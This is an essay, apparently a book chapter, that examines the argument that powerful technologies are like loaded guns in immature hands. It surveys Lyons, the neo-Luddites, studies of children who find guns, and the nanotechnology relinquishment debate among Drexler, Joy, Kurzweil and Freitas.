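Lyons argued that a power has a value before anyone uses it, and that this value depends on how its holder is likely to use it. He was replying to defenders of technology, who often say that it is neutral and that blaming it for what people do with it is like blaming the crucifixion on hammers and nails. In an example from *Are Luddites Confused?*, an eight-year-old with a car might drive a sick person to hospital, but he is much more likely to do harm with it, so it is bad that he has the car even while it is parked. Similarly, speed is a defect in a blind horse even before it runs. Lyons thought of power as a multiplier that makes wisdom more valuable and folly more harmful, so a foolish person is better off with less of it.

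This seems right, but it does not establish the general presumption against technology that Lyons wanted. If the value of a power depends on who holds it, speed is still a virtue in a horse that can see. Most people are also sensible about some things and foolish about others. Lyons therefore had to show that people are likely to misuse most new powers, which is an empirical claim.

The word "likely" also needs care. In any given year, the most likely outcome is that nobody fires a nuclear arsenal, but that does not make the arsenal safe. Each possible use should be weighted by its consequences as well as its probability, as in the earlier comparison of expected losses. The difference is easy to miss in the car example because considering only the most probable use leads to the same conclusion.

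Philosophers still argue about whether technology is neutral, mostly by asking whether objects can contain values. Joseph Pitt, a prominent defender of neutrality, argued in 2014 that if a bridge contained values, someone should be able to point to them, and all he could see was brick, stone and pavement. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, replies that people can find the values by asking why an object is shaped as it is. Some city benches have high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. If the bars have no other reasonable purpose, the bench embodies that aim on Miller's account. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, rejects some of Miller's arguments but also concludes that technology can carry values. On his view, nobody can properly describe an artefact without saying what it is for, and observers can identify its functions, including harmful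 ones that nobody intended.

Lyons does not need to win this dispute, because a gun is a bad thing for a four-year-old to have even if it contains no values. The dispute matters more for objects that perhaps nobody should ever build. Miller argues that if death camps were neutral, engineers would have to weigh their possible good and bad uses, but if the camps are inherently evil, engineers should refuse to build them even during a zombie plague. Few technologies that people compare to loaded guns are like death camps, because most are dual use.

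A tool can also do harm in the hands of people who are neither foolish nor wicked. Lyons thought the world would be better off without factory fishing ships. A captain may understand that the fleet is emptying the sea, but if he alone catches less, other ships will take the fish. Making each captain wiser would not fix this failure to act together, which was described earlier. Older boats could not catch enough to cause the problem.

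### What children do when they find a gun

Researchers have tested the literal case by watching children who find real guns. For *Seeing is believing* (2001), Geoffrey Jackman and colleagues put 64 boys aged 8 to 12, in groups of two or three, into a room with two water pistols and a real handgun hidden in drawers. They watched through a one-way mirror for up to 15 minutes, and a transmitter in the handgun switched on a light whenever someone pulled the trigger hard enough to fire it. Of the 29 groups, 21 found the handgun, 16 handled it, and in 10 at least one boy pulled the trigger.

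About half of the 48 boys who found the gun thought it was a toy or were not sure. This partly excuses them, but it also shows how little a child may understand about what he is holding. The parents' estimates of their sons' interest in guns did not predict what the boys did. More than 90% of those who handled the gun or pulled the trigger said they had already received some safety instruction.

The sample was small, and the parents had volunteered, but a larger randomised trial, *Effect of Exposure to Gun Violence in Video Games*, had similar results. After a session with a video game, 220 of the trial's 242 children found a handgun. Only 13 told an adult without touching it, while 120 touched it and 39 pulled the trigger. Children whose game included guns pulled the trigger at themselves or their partner about three times on average, compared with 0.14 times for children whose game was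 non-violent. So what a child is likely to do with a gun depends on the circumstances as well as the child's age.

Training has a mixed record. *Teaching firearm safety to children* (2002) reports a randomised study in which 34 children aged 4 to 7 took a week-long safety programme and 36 did not. When researchers later left pairs of children with a pistol, 53% of the pairs played with it, and the training made no difference. *An evaluation of two procedures for training skills to prevent gun play* compared the National Rifle Association's Eddie Eagle programme with a course in which children rehearsed what to do and got feedback. Both taught four- and five-year-olds to recite the rule, but only the rehearsal course taught them to act it out, and even the children who took that course did not reliably follow the rule when they found a gun outside the lessons. Miltenberger, Flessner and colleagues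 (2004) got better results with six children aged 6 and 7 in *Evaluation of behavioral skills training to prevent gun play in children*. Three learned the skills from rehearsal, and the other three did so after further practice in a realistic setting.

The best result is from a 2023 trial that Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman ran with 226 children aged 8 to 12 and described in The Conversation's *A 1-minute gun safety video helped preteen children be more careful*. Half of the children watched a one-minute video at home in which a uniformed police chief explained gun safety, and the rest watched one about car safety. A week later, after watching scenes from a violent film, the children played in pairs in a laboratory where handguns were hidden in a drawer. Of those who found the guns, about 9% of the children who had seen the gun video pulled a trigger, compared with about 30% of the others.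 But roughly 39% of the children who had seen the gun video still touched a gun, so the video is not a substitute for locking guns away.

These experiments measure what happens once a child has found a gun, which is fairly rare. About 4.6 million American children lived in a home with a loaded, unlocked gun in 2021, and there are roughly 350 unintentional shootings by children a year, according to counts based on news reports. Even if all those shootings happened in such homes, the chance would be below one in ten thousand per child per year. This leaves out suicide, which kills more American children with guns than accidents do. Because a shooting in any particular home is improbable, the case for locking the gun away rests on how terrible a shooting is and how little a lock costs.

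There are several options between giving a child a gun and banning guns. In 2005, David Grossman and colleagues compared guns that children and teenagers had used in suicide attempts or accidental shootings with similar guns from other homes, and found that locked storage was associated with about 73% lower odds of an incident. Safer households may be more likely to lock up their guns, so locks may explain only part of the difference. Many American states punish adults who leave guns where children can get them. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, gives its highest rating to the evidence that such laws reduce firearm suicides and accidental shootings among young people. Engineers have built guns that fire only for an authorised user. Age limits on sales restrict young people's access to guns while leaving them available to adults, and some families let older children shoot under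 supervision. *Study protocol* (Schwebel, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned trial of a website that teaches children to hunt and shoot safely and to control their impulses.

In the earlier inequality, a lock greatly reduces *p*, the chance of misuse. It also slightly reduces *s*, the share of an outside threat that the gun prevents, because the owner needs time to open the cabinet. If the gun protects anyone at all, locking it up is usually much better than leaving it loaded on the table or having no gun.

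People dispute whether a handgun in the home protects those who live there. In a study published in 2022, David Studdert and colleagues followed 17.6 million California adults who did not own handguns from 2004 to 2016, and compared those who lived with a handgun owner with those who did not. Those who lived with an owner died by homicide at about 2.3 times the rate of the others. They were about seven times as likely to be shot dead at home by a spouse or partner, and 84% of the victims of such shootings were women. The researchers found no sign that handguns protected the people who lived with them. But some families may have acquired a gun because they were already in danger, and the study could only partly correct for that. Homicide was also rare in both groups, with 2,293 deaths in all.

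Survey estimates of defensive gun use differ widely. The criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz telephoned about 5,000 American adults in 1993 and estimated some 2.5 million defensive uses a year. Estimates from the government's National Crime Victimization Survey are usually below 100,000. Its interviewers ask about self-defence only after someone has reported being the victim of a crime, so the survey may miss incidents in which a gun scared an intruder away early.

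But surveys can easily overcount rare events. About 1.3% of Kleck and Gertz's respondents reported a defensive use in the previous year. If the true figure was 0.05%, and 1.25% of everyone else exaggerated, misremembered the date or described a quarrel as self-defence, the survey would still have given 1.3%. A very large survey of gun owners in 2021 estimated about 1.7 million uses a year, but it also relied on people's own accounts. Even an honest account can show only that someone used a gun, not what would have happened otherwise. Americans have kept guns at home for centuries, and researchers still cannot agree on how much protection they provide, so claims about the protective benefit of a new technology should be modest.

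### Know-how and know-whether

Lyons expected people to misuse most new powers because he thought know-whether tends to fall behind know-how. Know-how is the skill of reaching a narrow, well-defined goal. Know-whether is the wisdom to judge whether to pursue the goal at all, which requires predicting all the relevant consequences and caring about other people and the future. Lyons thought know-how advances quickly because specialists can ignore everything outside their field, while know-whether requires people to look at everything at once.

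Lyons's example is a man who learns karate, becomes overconfident and picks a fight with someone who has a gun. He lacks the judgment to walk away, and although he fights in the safest way possible, he is killed. Without the karate he would presumably never have tried, so Lyons blamed the skill for his death. He added that the man's parents could reasonably come to loathe martial arts and would want to keep them from his hot-headed younger brother.

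The example shows that a skill can be bad for the person who has it. It is weaker evidence about skill in general, because Lyons chose a student who died. To find out whether karate does more harm than good, one would have to look at all the students, including those who became calmer or got away from an attacker. The parents have a good reason to keep the younger brother out of the class, but only because he is a hothead.

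Lyons also used the example of African honeybees, which scientists in Brazil imported in the 1950s to breed a better bee for the tropics. In 1957 some swarms escaped and spread their aggressive strain through the Americas. *Are Luddites Confused?* says the scientists took fifty times more care than anyone had before, when they needed to take a hundred times more. The scientist responsible went unpunished and got a promotion. Lyons concluded that standards of care rise slowly, and that people should avoid any material that demands a sudden large increase in caution.

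However, standards can improve greatly over time. The statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimate that about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings on commercial flights between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. This roughly 39-fold improvement took half a century, during which investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their practice. So Lyons was too pessimistic about know-whether in general, but his advice about sudden jumps still holds, because an industry cannot learn this way if its first serious accident leaves no chance to correct the mistake.

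His claim that humans show no noticeable progress in virtue is also doubtful. Most societies once accepted slavery, and every government now outlaws it. In western Europe, the homicide rate fell from perhaps 20 or more per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to around one today. But it is hard to say whether the homicide rate fell because of better character or better policing. Nor do these changes show that wisdom grows as fast as destructive power, which increased a thousandfold or more in a decade as governments moved from conventional bombs to hydrogen bombs.

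### Blind change in organised systems

Lyons's other main argument does not require anyone to misuse anything:

1. Every large innovation has some effects that people foresee and some that they do not.
2. The foreseen effects are usually good, since rational people would not otherwise bring them about.
3. The unforeseen effects are mostly bad, because they are blind changes to organised systems.
4. Recent technology is so powerful that its unforeseen effects far outweigh the foreseen ones.
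5. Therefore, new technology will probably do more harm than good.

The claim that blind change is mostly bad rests on counting possibilities. A child's toys are usually out of place because there are many more wrong places for them than right ones. Similarly, a blind man who pushes a screwdriver into a watch is far more likely to wreck it than repair it. Lyons thought human societies and the natural world are organised like the watch, so random interference will usually damage them.

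The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher had worked out something similar for evolution in 1930. In his model an organism has *n* traits and is at some distance *d* from the best possible design. A random mutation moves it a distance *r* in a random direction. When *n* is large, the chance that the mutation is an improvement is roughly

1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 traits, a step of 2% of the distance to the best design helps about 46% of the time, whereas a step of 40% of that distance helps only about 2% of the time.

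This supports Lyons where the change is large and the system is complicated and already works well. It helps him little with small changes, or with systems that work badly, because the step is then a smaller fraction of the distance to the best design. A random change is unlikely to improve a watch that keeps good time, but human life in 1700 was less obviously like a good watch, since roughly half of all children died before they grew up.

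Evolution also shows that blind changes can produce improvement if something selects among them. Suppose engineers try ten innovations whose effects nobody can predict. Nine each do one unit of harm a year, and one does five units of good. If people keep all ten for twenty years, they lose 80 units overall. If they notice the bad ones and drop them after a year, they lose 9 and gain 100, a net gain of 91. Most of the innovations were bad, as Lyons would expect, but trying them was still worthwhile.

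This hope depends on people noticing the harm, being able to stop it and finding that stopping is enough. Lyons was sceptical. He pointed out that people also attempt repairs without fully understanding their effects. Planters in Hawaii brought in mongooses to kill rats that earlier ships had introduced, but the mongooses hunted by day and the rats came out at night, and the mongooses wiped out several species of bird instead. Lyons also doubted that nature could absorb modern technology by itself, since ecosystems have never had to evolve a response to such fast and forceful changes.

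Damage to the ozone layer is probably the best test of Lyons's argument, because scientists were debating it when his paper appeared. Manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants from about 1930. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. The treaty worked, but scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover fully until the 2060s. So people can reverse a large unforeseen harm, but this one will have taken well over a century to reverse, counting from the first sales. The African bees are a worse case, since nobody could recapture them once they were breeding in the wild. Lyons's argument is strongest against technologies that spread by themselves or that whole societies come to depend on before the damage shows.

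Lyons allowed for some unforeseen benefits, but he mistakenly treated all unforeseen effects as random. Someone else may have chosen an effect that the inventor did not foresee. The physicists who built the first laser in 1960 did not have eye surgery or internet cables in mind. Other people later looked for useful things to do with it and kept the ones that worked. Criminals and armies also look for new uses, so the unforeseen effects may not be good on balance. But the comparison with a blind man and a watch is misleading, because many later users can see what they are doing.

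Lyons gave little evidence that unforeseen effects now far outweigh foreseen ones. He cited cars, which people expected to make travel easier but which also transformed families, cities, the atmosphere and the politics of the Middle East. Cars fit his account well, but the smallpox vaccine and the atomic bomb do not. The vaccine mainly prevented smallpox, as intended, and the bomb's makers knew it could destroy cities. Settling the point would require a large and fair sample of technologies, and it is hard to see how anyone could compile one, because unforeseen effects continue for centuries.

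### Are people better off than before?

The obvious objection is that technology has made life much better. Schmidtz, in *Science, Technology, and Value*, credits it with adding decades to life expectancy and making humanity thousands of times more productive. Lyons replied that the average person's life has improved, but that the number of miserable people has grown because the population has. He argued that about half a billion people lived without electricity before the scientific revolution, and that a billion or more did in his own day.

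He supported this with two imaginary families. One has two miserable children with severe deformities and one happy, healthy child. The other has four such miserable children and eight happy ones. Only a third of the children in the larger family are miserable, compared with two thirds in the smaller one, but Lyons did not think the larger family was an improvement.

Whether he is right depends on how much a miserable life counts against a happy one. Let a happy life be worth 1 and a miserable one be worth −*m*. The small family is then worth 1 − 2*m* and the large one 8 − 4*m*, so the large family is better in total unless *m* is more than 3.5. Some people do give suffering that much weight. But counting only the number of miserable people implies that an empty world would be better than any world with even one miserable person in it, which few people accept.

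The facts have also moved against Lyons since 1979, though less completely than his critics might expect. The World Bank now counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than about $3 a day. By that measure about 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, and roughly 800 million are today. Somewhat under 700 million people lack electricity. Both numbers have fallen a great deal while the population has grown, but both are still larger than the entire population of the world around 1500. If one accepts Lyons's way of counting, and his starting point, he was right when he wrote and is still right about poverty and electricity. (It is doubtful that anyone in 1500 was miserable for want of electricity.)

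Child deaths are a better measure of misery, and by that measure his reply fails. In the sixteenth century, the world had about half a billion people and probably some 20 million births a year. If a third of those children died before the age of five, nearly 7 million died each year. The number rose with population to about 13 million in 1990, but has since fallen below 5 million, in a world with more than 8 billion people. So fewer young children now die each year than before the scientific revolution. Vaccines, clean water, fertiliser and antibiotics account for much of the decline.

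Lyons could answer that he left out animals. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them from factory farms, which did not exist before the twentieth century. If the suffering of chickens and pigs counts for much, total misery may well have grown enormously.

He had another reply, which data on poverty and health cannot answer. Technology has created a danger of annihilation that earlier people never faced, and this danger is a harm even if the worst never happens. Schmidtz concedes the point, and says that humanity could have blown itself up in 1962 and may still be close to disaster. People would see a long run of improving statistics whether or not that danger remained. The record therefore refutes the idea that technology has made ordinary human life worse, but it is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, which the "loaded guns" argument is mainly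 about.

### The neo-Luddites blame the system

In *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*, Chellis Glendinning (1990), a psychologist in New Mexico, tried to give people who distrusted modern technology a common programme. She proposed dismantling nuclear, chemical and electromagnetic technologies, genetic engineering, television and computers, but insisted that neo-Luddites were not against technology as such. She favoured solar, wind and water power under local control, organic farming, methods of resolving conflicts, and decentralised social arrangements that encourage people to take responsibility. She thought the people who use a technology should create it, instead of engineers and companies that profit from mass production. She also wanted Western societies to stop seeing humans as the masters of nature.

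Lyons worried about fallible human beings in general, whereas she blamed the institutions that develop technologies for profit and power, and the large systems that those technologies require. She would have objected to a nuclear power station even if the public were wiser, because it would still need experts, guards and a central authority. She also would not have wanted a government or a company to act as the adult and lock the dangerous tools away, because she trusted those bodies least.

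Kirkpatrick Sale made a similar case at greater length in *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), a history of the English Luddites that ends with lessons for the present. He held that technologies are never neutral, that industrialism always destroys settled ways of life, and that the nation state will always defend it. He called for resistance that would force a public debate about the survival of industrial society. His *Neo-Luddites and Lessons from the Luddites* traces modern unease about technology partly to Hiroshima and the German death camps, and then to environmental dangers, such as the pesticide DDT, that became known in the 1960s and 1970s.

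Sale's position partly overlaps with the immaturity argument. In one of his lessons, he borrows the critic Herbert Read's remark that only a people serving an apprenticeship to nature can be trusted with machines. This is a condition for maturity, although it concerns humility and contact with the natural world more than good judgement about risk.

Some disasters are more the fault of institutions than of immature users. When American companies began to sell leaded petrol in 1923, everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous, and doctors warned against it. The companies had the know-whether, or could easily have got it, but they also had a patent and a profitable product. Drivers could hardly have prevented the damage by becoming wiser.

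But the neo-Luddites' remedy does little to prevent misuse by small groups and individuals. Local, decentralised technology puts power in more hands, and one person is enough to misuse a sufficiently dangerous tool. An embarrassing example for the movement was Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematician who lived in a cabin without electricity and killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. Newspapers printed his manifesto against industrial society in 1995, and Joy later quoted from it. Most neo-Luddites rejected his violence. Sale protested by smashing a computer with a sledgehammer on stage in January 1995. In *The Luddites are Back*, Bauerlein (1996) calls this a performance and thinks Kaczynski's killings were one too, in a creepier sense.

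Others in the movement were milder still. In *In Defense of the Living Earth*, Roszak thought a neo-Luddite could enjoy films and electricity, and he admired the word processor he was writing on, although he feared where dependence on computers would lead. In *Beardless in Barnesville*, Glenn (1996) describes attending the Second Luddite Congress in Ohio in April 1996. He had low expectations because the only neo-Luddites he had met were intellectuals who flew between conferences with their laptops and people who could not work their digital watches.

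Jerry Mander, a former advertising executive and another leading neo-Luddite, judged technology by its record. In an interview with the Los Angeles Times (1992), he said that people had been promised peace, universal health, equality and leisure from technology for a hundred years, and asked whether these had arrived. Plainly, not all of them have. But technology can fall short of such promises and still improve life greatly, as the figures for child deaths show, so his argument counts more against the promises than against technology.

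In March 1995 Sale bet Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of Wired magazine, $1,000 that industrial civilisation would collapse by 2020, with a worldwide economic breakdown, war between rich and poor, and large-scale environmental disasters. William Patrick, the book editor who had agreed to judge the bet, awarded it to Kelly at the end of 2020 but thought the result was close, mainly because of environmental damage.

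## Nanotechnology and the proposal to give it up, 1986 to 2004

Lyons and the neo-Luddites mostly judged technologies that people already used, but the argument over nanotechnology concerned machines that nobody had built and that some chemists thought impossible. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, described these machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He thought they might cure most diseases and make almost anything cheaply, but he also explained how they might destroy every living thing. He still wanted people to develop them, whereas Bill Joy concluded in 2000 that the same dangers were a reason to stop.

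### Assemblers and gray goo

Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which programmable molecular machines would build products atom by atom. Most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology is different. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* doesn't count nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes as this kind of manufacturing, because no one can use them to program the production of large objects.

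Drexler called his machines assemblers. Each would resemble a factory smaller than a living cell. Conveyors would carry molecules to an arm about a hundred atoms long, the arm would move each molecule into place, and a chemical reaction would bond it there. A molecular tape with a pattern of bumps would control the arm, much as punched paper tape controlled early computers. With the right tape, an assembler could build another assembler and then copy the tape.

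*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reprints Drexler's estimate of how fast self-copying machines could multiply. Drexler thought such a machine would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies would make copies too, so the number would double every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours there would be more than 68 billion machines (2<sup>36</sup>).

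If those 68 billion machines were mostly carbon, they would weigh only about a milligram in total. Their weight would reach a ton a little over eight hours later. Someone who checked the bottle after ten hours might see a speck and think little was happening.

The machines in Drexler's example float in a bottle of prepared chemicals and stop when the chemicals run out. He worried about replicators that could live outdoors on sunlight or organic matter. They might outcompete bacteria, blow around like pollen, and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field called this scenario gray goo, though Drexler noted that the replicators need not be gray or gooey. The name was a reminder that something could win an evolutionary contest without being worth anything. Writers had voiced fears of self-replicating machines in every decade since the 1910s, according to Freitas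 and Merkle, but Drexler was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular ones.

### Why Drexler preferred shields to a ban

Drexler considered a ban and rejected it. He argued that if one country stopped, others would continue. A worldwide agreement would offer enormous rewards for cheating and would be very hard to verify, because the work might need only small laboratories. He also thought that only nanotechnology could defend people against hostile nanotechnology, so those who kept the agreement would have no protection from those who broke it.

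Drexler proposed sealed laboratories to prevent accidents. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a later book he wrote with two co-authors, explains why these could be tiny. A wall one centimetre thick around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across is like a wall kilometres thick around a person. A spark of static electricity could incinerate everything inside. Researchers could experiment freely, and only designs that had passed inspection would leave the laboratory.

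Sealed laboratories do not stop people from deliberately building replicators elsewhere. To guard against this, Drexler proposed active shields, a standing defence of small machines built with nanotechnology and spread through the environment. They would recognise and destroy dangerous replicators. He compared them to white blood cells.

A shield would have to be in place before an attack. If hostile replicators double every 1,000 seconds, defenders who destroy half of them in each period can hold the number of replicators steady. Defenders who arrive three hours late face about 1,800 times as many targets. Drexler thought defenders could prepare well in advance and outnumber any attacker, which is plausible if careful people get the technology first and have enough time to use it.

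Rival governments might not allow them that time. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, from the same later book, describes a scenario in which Japan leads in molecular manufacturing, Europe and the United States race to catch up, and all sides start military programmes. A shield does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because machines that can find and destroy replicators anywhere on Earth could probably destroy a rival's factories too. Each government would therefore have reason to fear the others' shields.

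### Joy's case for stopping

Joy had known Drexler's ideas for years but had thought assemblers were a remote prospect. He changed his mind after talking with the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and hearing in 1999 that electronic components made of single molecules were becoming practical. By April 2000, when Wired published *Why the future doesn't need us*, he thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. He was hard to dismiss as a crank because he had co-chaired the president's advisory committee on information technology. Karin (2000) noted in a reply that he was repeating the warning on CNN and at the Aspen Institute.

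Joy thought these technologies would be harder to control than the bomb, since an assembler would need no scarce uranium or large plants that an international authority could regulate. Replication made the problem worse. An attacker needs another bomb for each city, but could let a single working replicator multiply, so the damage would hardly depend on the attacker's resources. Joy also pointed out that governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit.

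Joy was probably too quick to assume that knowledge alone would be enough. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with plenty of money and several trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993. It harmed nobody, partly because the sect had used a vaccine strain that cannot cause the disease. The sect also made the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, far fewer than experts might have killed with the same money. Even with published knowledge, the sect still had a great deal of practical skill to acquire. Equipment that automates the skilled work would weaken this protection, and an assembler would be an extreme example.

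Joy rejected active shields, arguing that nothing could prevent a shield from developing an autoimmune disease and attacking the living world it was supposed to protect. Marlow (2004), who wrote a thriller about nanotechnology, also called the idea "seemingly suicidal".

Joy claimed that a planetary shield would be at least as dangerous as having no defence, but he did not show this, and the comparison with immune systems does not quite support it. Autoimmune diseases affect perhaps one person in ten, but people without a working immune system usually die young, so a defence that sometimes attacks its owner can still be well worth having. Scattered mistakes would matter little. Destroying one healthy cell in a million each year would not noticeably affect any animal or plant, since their bodies replace far more cells than that every day. The serious danger is a flaw shared by all the machines,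 which would make them attack the same healthy thing at once. Natural selection refined the immune system over hundreds of millions of years in which animals with bad ones died, and nobody could test a planetary shield that way, so Joy was right that one might be disastrous.

He concluded that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, though he admitted it would be hard to verify. Verification would require an inspection system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and people would have to give up some privacy and companies some trade secrets. Scientists and engineers would need to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

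The treaty on biological weapons is a discouraging precedent because it failed to stop the Soviet programme. Nanotechnology would probably be harder to inspect. Weapons inspectors know that anthrax is suspicious, but chemists, chip designers and microscope makers could all contribute to an assembler without intending to. Joy never said where their research should end.

### Lovins on technologies for a wiser species

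Amory Lovins, a physicist who co-founded the Rocky Mountain Institute, which mostly researches energy, supported Joy with a version of the immaturity argument. In a commentary on Joy's essay, he wrote that in little more than half a century humanity had developed at least four technologies fit only "for a wise, far-seeing, and incorruptible people", a phrase he took from someone he did not name. The four were nuclear fission, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. He described molecular biologists as very clever kids with doctorates who were playing with things they did not understand.

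His more distinctive claim was that people would lose little by giving these technologies up. He thought nuclear power was a commercial failure compared with energy efficiency and renewables, and that genetically modified crops offered little that ecologically informed farming could not. He also argued that other techniques could already save as much material and energy as people expected nanotechnology to save, without its potential for microbe-sized weapons. In terms of the earlier inequality, he was arguing that *B*, the ordinary benefit of having the tool, was close to zero. If so, even a small risk of misuse might justify giving up the tool.

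Lovins was right that renewable energy would grow much faster than nuclear power, but he was too dismissive of genetic engineering. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim reviewed 147 studies in 2014 and found that genetically modified crops had raised yields by about 22% on average and cut the use of chemical pesticides by about 37%. He also did not mention that diabetics had been using insulin from gene-spliced bacteria since 1982. Lovins's rule is still a good one when a safer tool does the same job, but someone has to check this for each use.

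### Would only the unscrupulous continue?

Max More, a philosopher who co-founded the Extropy Institute, replied to Joy within weeks in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000). He argued that relinquishment was unethical because it would deny people cures for ageing and disease. He also argued that it would be useless for survival, since conscientious researchers would comply and less scrupulous ones would not, so the worst people would have the technology first.

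This is a good objection, but it leaves out how much unscrupulous people learn from everyone else. The first Soviet atomic bomb closely copied an American design that spies had supplied. Without an American bomb to copy, Soviet scientists would probably have needed longer.

Suppose that careful researchers would build an assembler in ten years, and that careless ones would copy their work two years later. If the careful researchers stop, the careless ones have to do everything themselves and need fifteen years. Relinquishment then delays the careless researchers by three years, but it gives up the two-year head start in which someone could have built a defence. More's argument holds if two years are enough to build one, or if the careless researchers were not relying on anyone else's work. If two years are too few, the head start helps little, and the delay may be better.

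### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

Kurzweil, from whom Joy had partly learned of the dangers, accepted that they were real but thought broad relinquishment was impossible and wrong. He argued mainly that the same technologies are both dangerous and beneficial. A biologist who knows how to reprogram a cell to cure cancer has much of the knowledge needed to make a new disease. He added that nanotechnology results from thousands of small advances in many industries, nearly all harmless in themselves. To stop it, a government would have to stop almost all technical progress, and he thought only a totalitarian government could attempt that.

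Von Neumann had made the same point when he wrote that the lions could not be separated from the lambs. But Kurzweil also proposed what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which would make no sense if dangerous and useful machines were the same. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, an organisation Drexler founded, that nobody should build machines able to replicate in a natural environment. The two positions are compatible if dangerous and useful machines are different but depend on the same knowledge. People could then learn everything about assemblers and still refuse to build any that could replicate in the wild.

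He also wanted to forbid replicators that carry their own instructions. Under Merkle's "broadcast architecture", the machines would receive each instruction from a central computer, so they would stop copying themselves if the broadcast stopped. Engineers could also prevent the machines from evolving by encrypting the instructions, because a chance error would then produce nonsense instead of a slightly different working design.

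These precautions guard well against carelessness but much less well against malice, because someone who wants to build gray goo can leave them out. The central computer also raises the question of who should act as the adult, since whoever controls it controls every machine that depends on it. A thief who obtained its codes might gain the same control.

Kurzweil thought defences would keep up with attackers, and he cited computer viruses as evidence. Programmers had been writing self-replicating software for years, yet antivirus companies had kept the damage to a small fraction of the value of computers. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He thought this made people more willing to release them and less serious about stopping them, and that both attitudes would change if the viruses were deadly.

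He may be right about attitudes, but the comparison fails in another way. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later a program called WannaCry used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, and British hospitals had to cancel about 19,000 appointments because they had not installed the fix on many of their machines. Victims recovered by cleaning the machines and restoring their files from backups, but a forest cannot be restored that way.

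In October 2005, Joy and Kurzweil wrote together in The New York Times that the US government should not have published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. They called for a very large programme to develop defences against new viruses. Kurzweil was therefore willing to withhold a specific piece of knowledge, and Joy was willing to rely partly on defence, but they still differed about how much else people should give up.

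### Doubting the danger, or trusting society

The technology writer George Gilder, who had organised the conference where Joy met Kurzweil, and his colleague Richard Vigilante attacked the essay in The American Spectator in 2001. They doubted that the dangers were real and thought Joy was giving opponents of free markets a new excuse to control technology. Kurzweil also opposed broad relinquishment, but he thought the dangers were real. Molecular machines powerful enough to repair a body from inside could presumably also damage one.

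So far Gilder and Vigilante have been right that nanotechnology would not bring disaster. But Millikan was just as confident about atomic energy, and he was wrong. Doubt about whether a technology will work is a reason to lower the estimated chance of harm, but it is still necessary to ask how bad the harm would be. The political motives of those who raise a warning also do not affect whether it is true.

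John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, two researchers on technology and organisations, made a more interesting reply in *The Invisible Future*. They placed Joy beside Einstein and Oppenheimer, who also warned about a technology they understood, but they thought he had left society out of his forecast. He treated technology as if it developed on its own until it overwhelmed people, but in practice courts, customers, governments and protesters push back as it develops. One of their examples was European opposition to genetically modified food, which grew quickly in the late 1990s.

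This is probably the best reason to distrust forecasts that extend a technical trend. It is less reassuring about a replicator that someone builds in secret, because people cannot oppose something they do not know about. The European example also shows that protest can stop a technology whether or not it is dangerous, since most scientific reviews have found no greater health risk from the modified foods on sale than from ordinary ones.

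### How fast could replicators spread unnoticed?

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Robert Freitas estimated how quickly replicators could consume the living world ("ecophagy" means eating the environment). The smallest replicator he thought plausible had about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing else limited them, such replicators could consume all life on Earth in roughly 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours.

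Replicators carried on the wind from one place, at about 10 metres a second, would take around three weeks to reach the other side of the Earth, though an attacker could shorten this by releasing them in many places. A shortage of an element such as sulphur might also slow them down.

Heat is the harder limit to overcome. Freitas assumed that replicators would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of new machinery, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. If they worked too fast, they would burn the plants they needed or boil the water in them. They would need about 20 months if they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection. Faster replicators would run hotter, so people would notice them sooner.

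In one of his examples, the replicators reach the heat limit when they have consumed only 0.001% of all living matter. Because of the limit, the remaining 17 or so doublings take about seven months. This largely rules out the world turning to dust before anyone can react, at least for replicators that eat living things.

Freitas also considered "gray dust", replicators that would float in the air, build themselves from its gases and run on sunlight. He thought they would be very difficult to make. If someone succeeded, the replicators could block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days, which leaves about three and a half hours between a noticeable dimming and darkness. Better dust monitors might detect them at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, a millionth of the amount needed for a noticeable dimming. But because growth is exponential, this would increase the warning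 only from three and a half hours to about fourteen.

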